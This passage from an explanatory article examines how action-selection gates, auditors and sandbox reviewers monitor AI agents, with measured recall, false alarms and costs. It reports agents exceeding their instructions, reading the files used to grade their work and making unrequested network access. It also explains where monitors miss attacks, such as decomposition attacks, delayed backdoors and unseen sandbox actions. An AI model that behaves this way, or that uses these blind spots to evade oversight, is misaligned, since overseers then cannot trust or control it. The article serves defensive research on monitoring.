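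If a rule applies, the system holds the action while a language model, the auditor, reads it along with the task description and the most recent log entries. The auditor classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one "malicious" or three "suspicious" verdicts, the system blocks the pending action, stops the agent and files a report.

The auditor also reads earlier entries, so the gate would not have to select every step of a decomposition attack. Selecting one late step could be enough if the important earlier steps are recent enough for the auditor to see.

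The researchers started with a single rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. Over five rounds, another language model revised the rules and the auditor's instructions together, based on missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (C ÷ C₀).

C is the number of tokens the auditor uses per session, and C₀ is the number it used with the starting rule. With this weighting, halving C counts as much as raising recall by five percentage points.

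### Savings and missed sessions

The final test had 81 harmful and 68 harmless sessions, on workplace tasks that the researchers had not used for tuning.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

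The tuned gate reduced token use by 69% and halved false alarms, but it detected 59 harmful sessions, down from 66 with full review. If 2% of sessions were harmful, full review of 1,000 sessions would produce about 16 true alarms and 115 false ones, compared with 15 and 58 for the tuned gate. An operator with few human reviewers might prefer the gate even if tokens were free.

The starting rule comes closest to selecting by category. It saved only 29% of the tokens, because much of an agent's work changes something. Its low recall probably had more to do with the auditor's original instructions, since the auditor still made four-fifths as many checks as in the full review. The tuned gate was more selective, but it used the arguments, which a category-only monitor can't see.

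Full review caught ten harmful sessions that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the gate hadn't sent the decisive action to the auditor. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded without the button's text, so the gate couldn't identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five sessions, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. The totals imply that the tuned system also caught three sessions that full review missed.

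The false-positive rate is uncertain, and was 24.2% on a separate set of 33 harmless sessions. Recall depends on whether refusals count as detections. In 14 of the 59 detections, the auditor's provider refused to process the text, and the researchers treated the refusal as an alarm. Without those 14, recall could be as low as 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for full review.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two systems of cooperating agents, one facing theft of a secret and the other destruction of data. With the gate, the auditor caught all 20 attacks before the harmful act and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. It used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than full review in the two systems. Most of the savings came from harmless runs in which the gate selected little. A company whose agents handle sensitive data all day would probably save less.

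### Why the gate limits recall

The auditor can't recognize harm in an action it never reads. Overall recall is therefore

recall = share of harmful sessions selected × share of those recognized.

For example, if the gate selects 60% of harmful sessions and the auditor recognizes 95% of those, recall is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%, and a perfect auditor would raise it only to 60%.

False-positive rates multiply in the same way. Suppose the gate also selects 10% of harmless sessions, and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of the harmless sessions it reads. With 100 harmful sessions among 10,000, these invented rates give:

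| | Auditor reads everything | Gate selects first |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions read | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 95 | 57 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 5 | 43 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |

Image recognition uses the same arithmetic in detectors called cascades. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives an example with 15 stages, each of which keeps at least 99.5% of the true matches and at most half of everything else. Together they keep about 93% of the matches (0.995¹⁵) and 0.003% of the rest (0.5¹⁵). An early stage may let through a lot of irrelevant material, but it must lose almost no true matches. A gate that loses 40% of harmful sessions falls far short of this standard, and an operator can improve it only by selecting more sessions for full review or by giving the gate better information.

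*Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) assumes that the stages make errors independently, which may not hold for agents. A gate tends to select the harmless sessions that look most like attacks, and the auditor may wrongly flag more than 5% of those. An operator therefore has to measure the auditor's error rates on sessions the gate selected.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured error rates for a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on each action it receives, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the classifier flags. On 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the fast classifier missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, so the slower check recognized about 89% of those it received. It also lowered the false-positive rate on ordinary actions from 8.5%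 to 0.4%. Both stages read content, so these figures show how the error rates of two stages combine, but not how well a monitor that sees only categories would work.

Splitting a task into steps gives the gate several chances to select one for full review. If it had an independent 20% chance of selecting each of six steps, it would select at least one in 74% of sessions (1 − 0.8⁶). But the chances are not independent when selection depends on category. A gate that ignores file reads would miss all six steps if each were a file read.

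### Selection in coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode already chooses what to review partly by type of action. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, as documented in November 2026, most file reads and edits in the working folder skip the classifier, while most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to it. When Claude Code itself requests the review, the classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not file reads, searches or any results. In the salary theft, it would receive the email's text and recipient, which it could compare with the user's request, but no record that the agent had opened the salary file.

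Some evidence suggests that read-only calls can safely skip review when the attacker is an outsider. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, had a language model list the tools and arguments each task should need, then used ordinary code to check every call against that plan. Exempting the 44 of 69 tools that only read the user's own data did not increase the share of attacks that got through at the harmful step, because the attacker needed the agent to write or send something. If the user is the attacker, reading may be enough, since the agent reports back to the user.

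Shavit also tested detectors based on behaviour, such as how often and how quickly an agent used each tool. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught 7% to 12% of hijacked sessions, compared with 76% for the plan check. A gate with that recall would keep most hijacked sessions from reaching the auditor. An operator could lower the gate's threshold, because a harmless session that reaches the auditor uses some tokens but need not cause an alarm.

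OpenAI's coding agent Codex selects actions for review by where they run instead of by their type. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which actions inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, run without review. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer read the other 720 and refused seven.

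In tests, this reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. That figure measures how well the reviewer recognizes harm in the requests it receives, not how much harm might occur inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intent could act unseen in the sandbox, and they recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside the reviewer.

People could review the selected actions instead, but they seem to do it badly when there are many. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Better selection might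 therefore improve human review as well as reduce its cost.

### What an agent's own log leaves out

When an agent runs a script, its own log typically has one entry for the command, however many files the script opens or computers it contacts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records this activity from outside the agent. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. It then checks the record with fixed rules rather than a language model.

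The security rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting computers that are not on an approved list. Tests of the rules used five types of attack hidden in "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can use. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It raised no alerts in 25 runs without the malicious instruction.

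All four misses were backdoors, which broke none of the rules because they changed a setting inside the workspace that would cause harm only later. A decomposition attack could go unnoticed for the same reason. The salary theft, for example, would probably break no rule if the company's mail service were on the approved list.

AgentSpy also found unexpected behaviour in runs with no attacker. Among 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs, two of the researchers found 16 with activity unrelated to the task, mostly unrequested network access. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade its work. An operator might want to know about such activity, but a monitor looking for attacks would have to tell it apart from misuse.

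Recording did not slow the agents significantly, but the tests were too small to detect anything less than a big slowdown. The record names programs, files and hosts, so it is much more detailed than a list of categories and raises more privacy concerns.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combines recording at this level with a language model that can block a system call before it takes effect. An average task required 28,167 decisions. Fixed rules and the reuse of earlier decisions settled all but 7.8 of them, which reduced the estimated cost of review from about $13 per task to less than half a cent.

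Attacks by outsiders succeeded in 36 of 340 tests with this protection, compared with 338 without it. Reused decisions caused only two of the 36. Most of the others involved a step that didn't look clearly unsafe by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. A detailed first stage can therefore cause very few missed attacks, but the model still has to recognize harm in a single ordinary-looking step. It received the user's task and the current tool call but not the earlier tool calls. Including those might have helped.

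### Private content and the sessions nobody reads

Selection limits how much content someone reads, but not how much the operator has to keep. Zhang and colleagues log everything, including the agent's reasoning. Storing the content under separate access rights, as OpenTelemetry recommends, would suit this design because the auditor could open only what the gate selects.

The auditor also reads entries from before the selected actions, which is partly why each audit by the tuned system used about 6,300 tokens. Auditing two actions could therefore expose much of a short session. Employees whose jobs involve payments or outgoing messages would also have their work read more often than other employees.

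An operator who investigates only selected sessions can't find out what the gate misses. Anthropic faced a similar limit when it compared harm under auto mode with harm under manual approval. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. This protected other users' privacy, but the results could not include harm in unflagged sessions.

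One remedy is to read a random sample of the sessions the gate passed over. In the illustration above, the gate passed over 8,950 sessions, 40 of which were harmful. The operator would have to read about 670 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one, which would increase the auditor's workload by almost two-thirds. Nearly all of the extra sessions would be the private work of people who had done nothing wrong.
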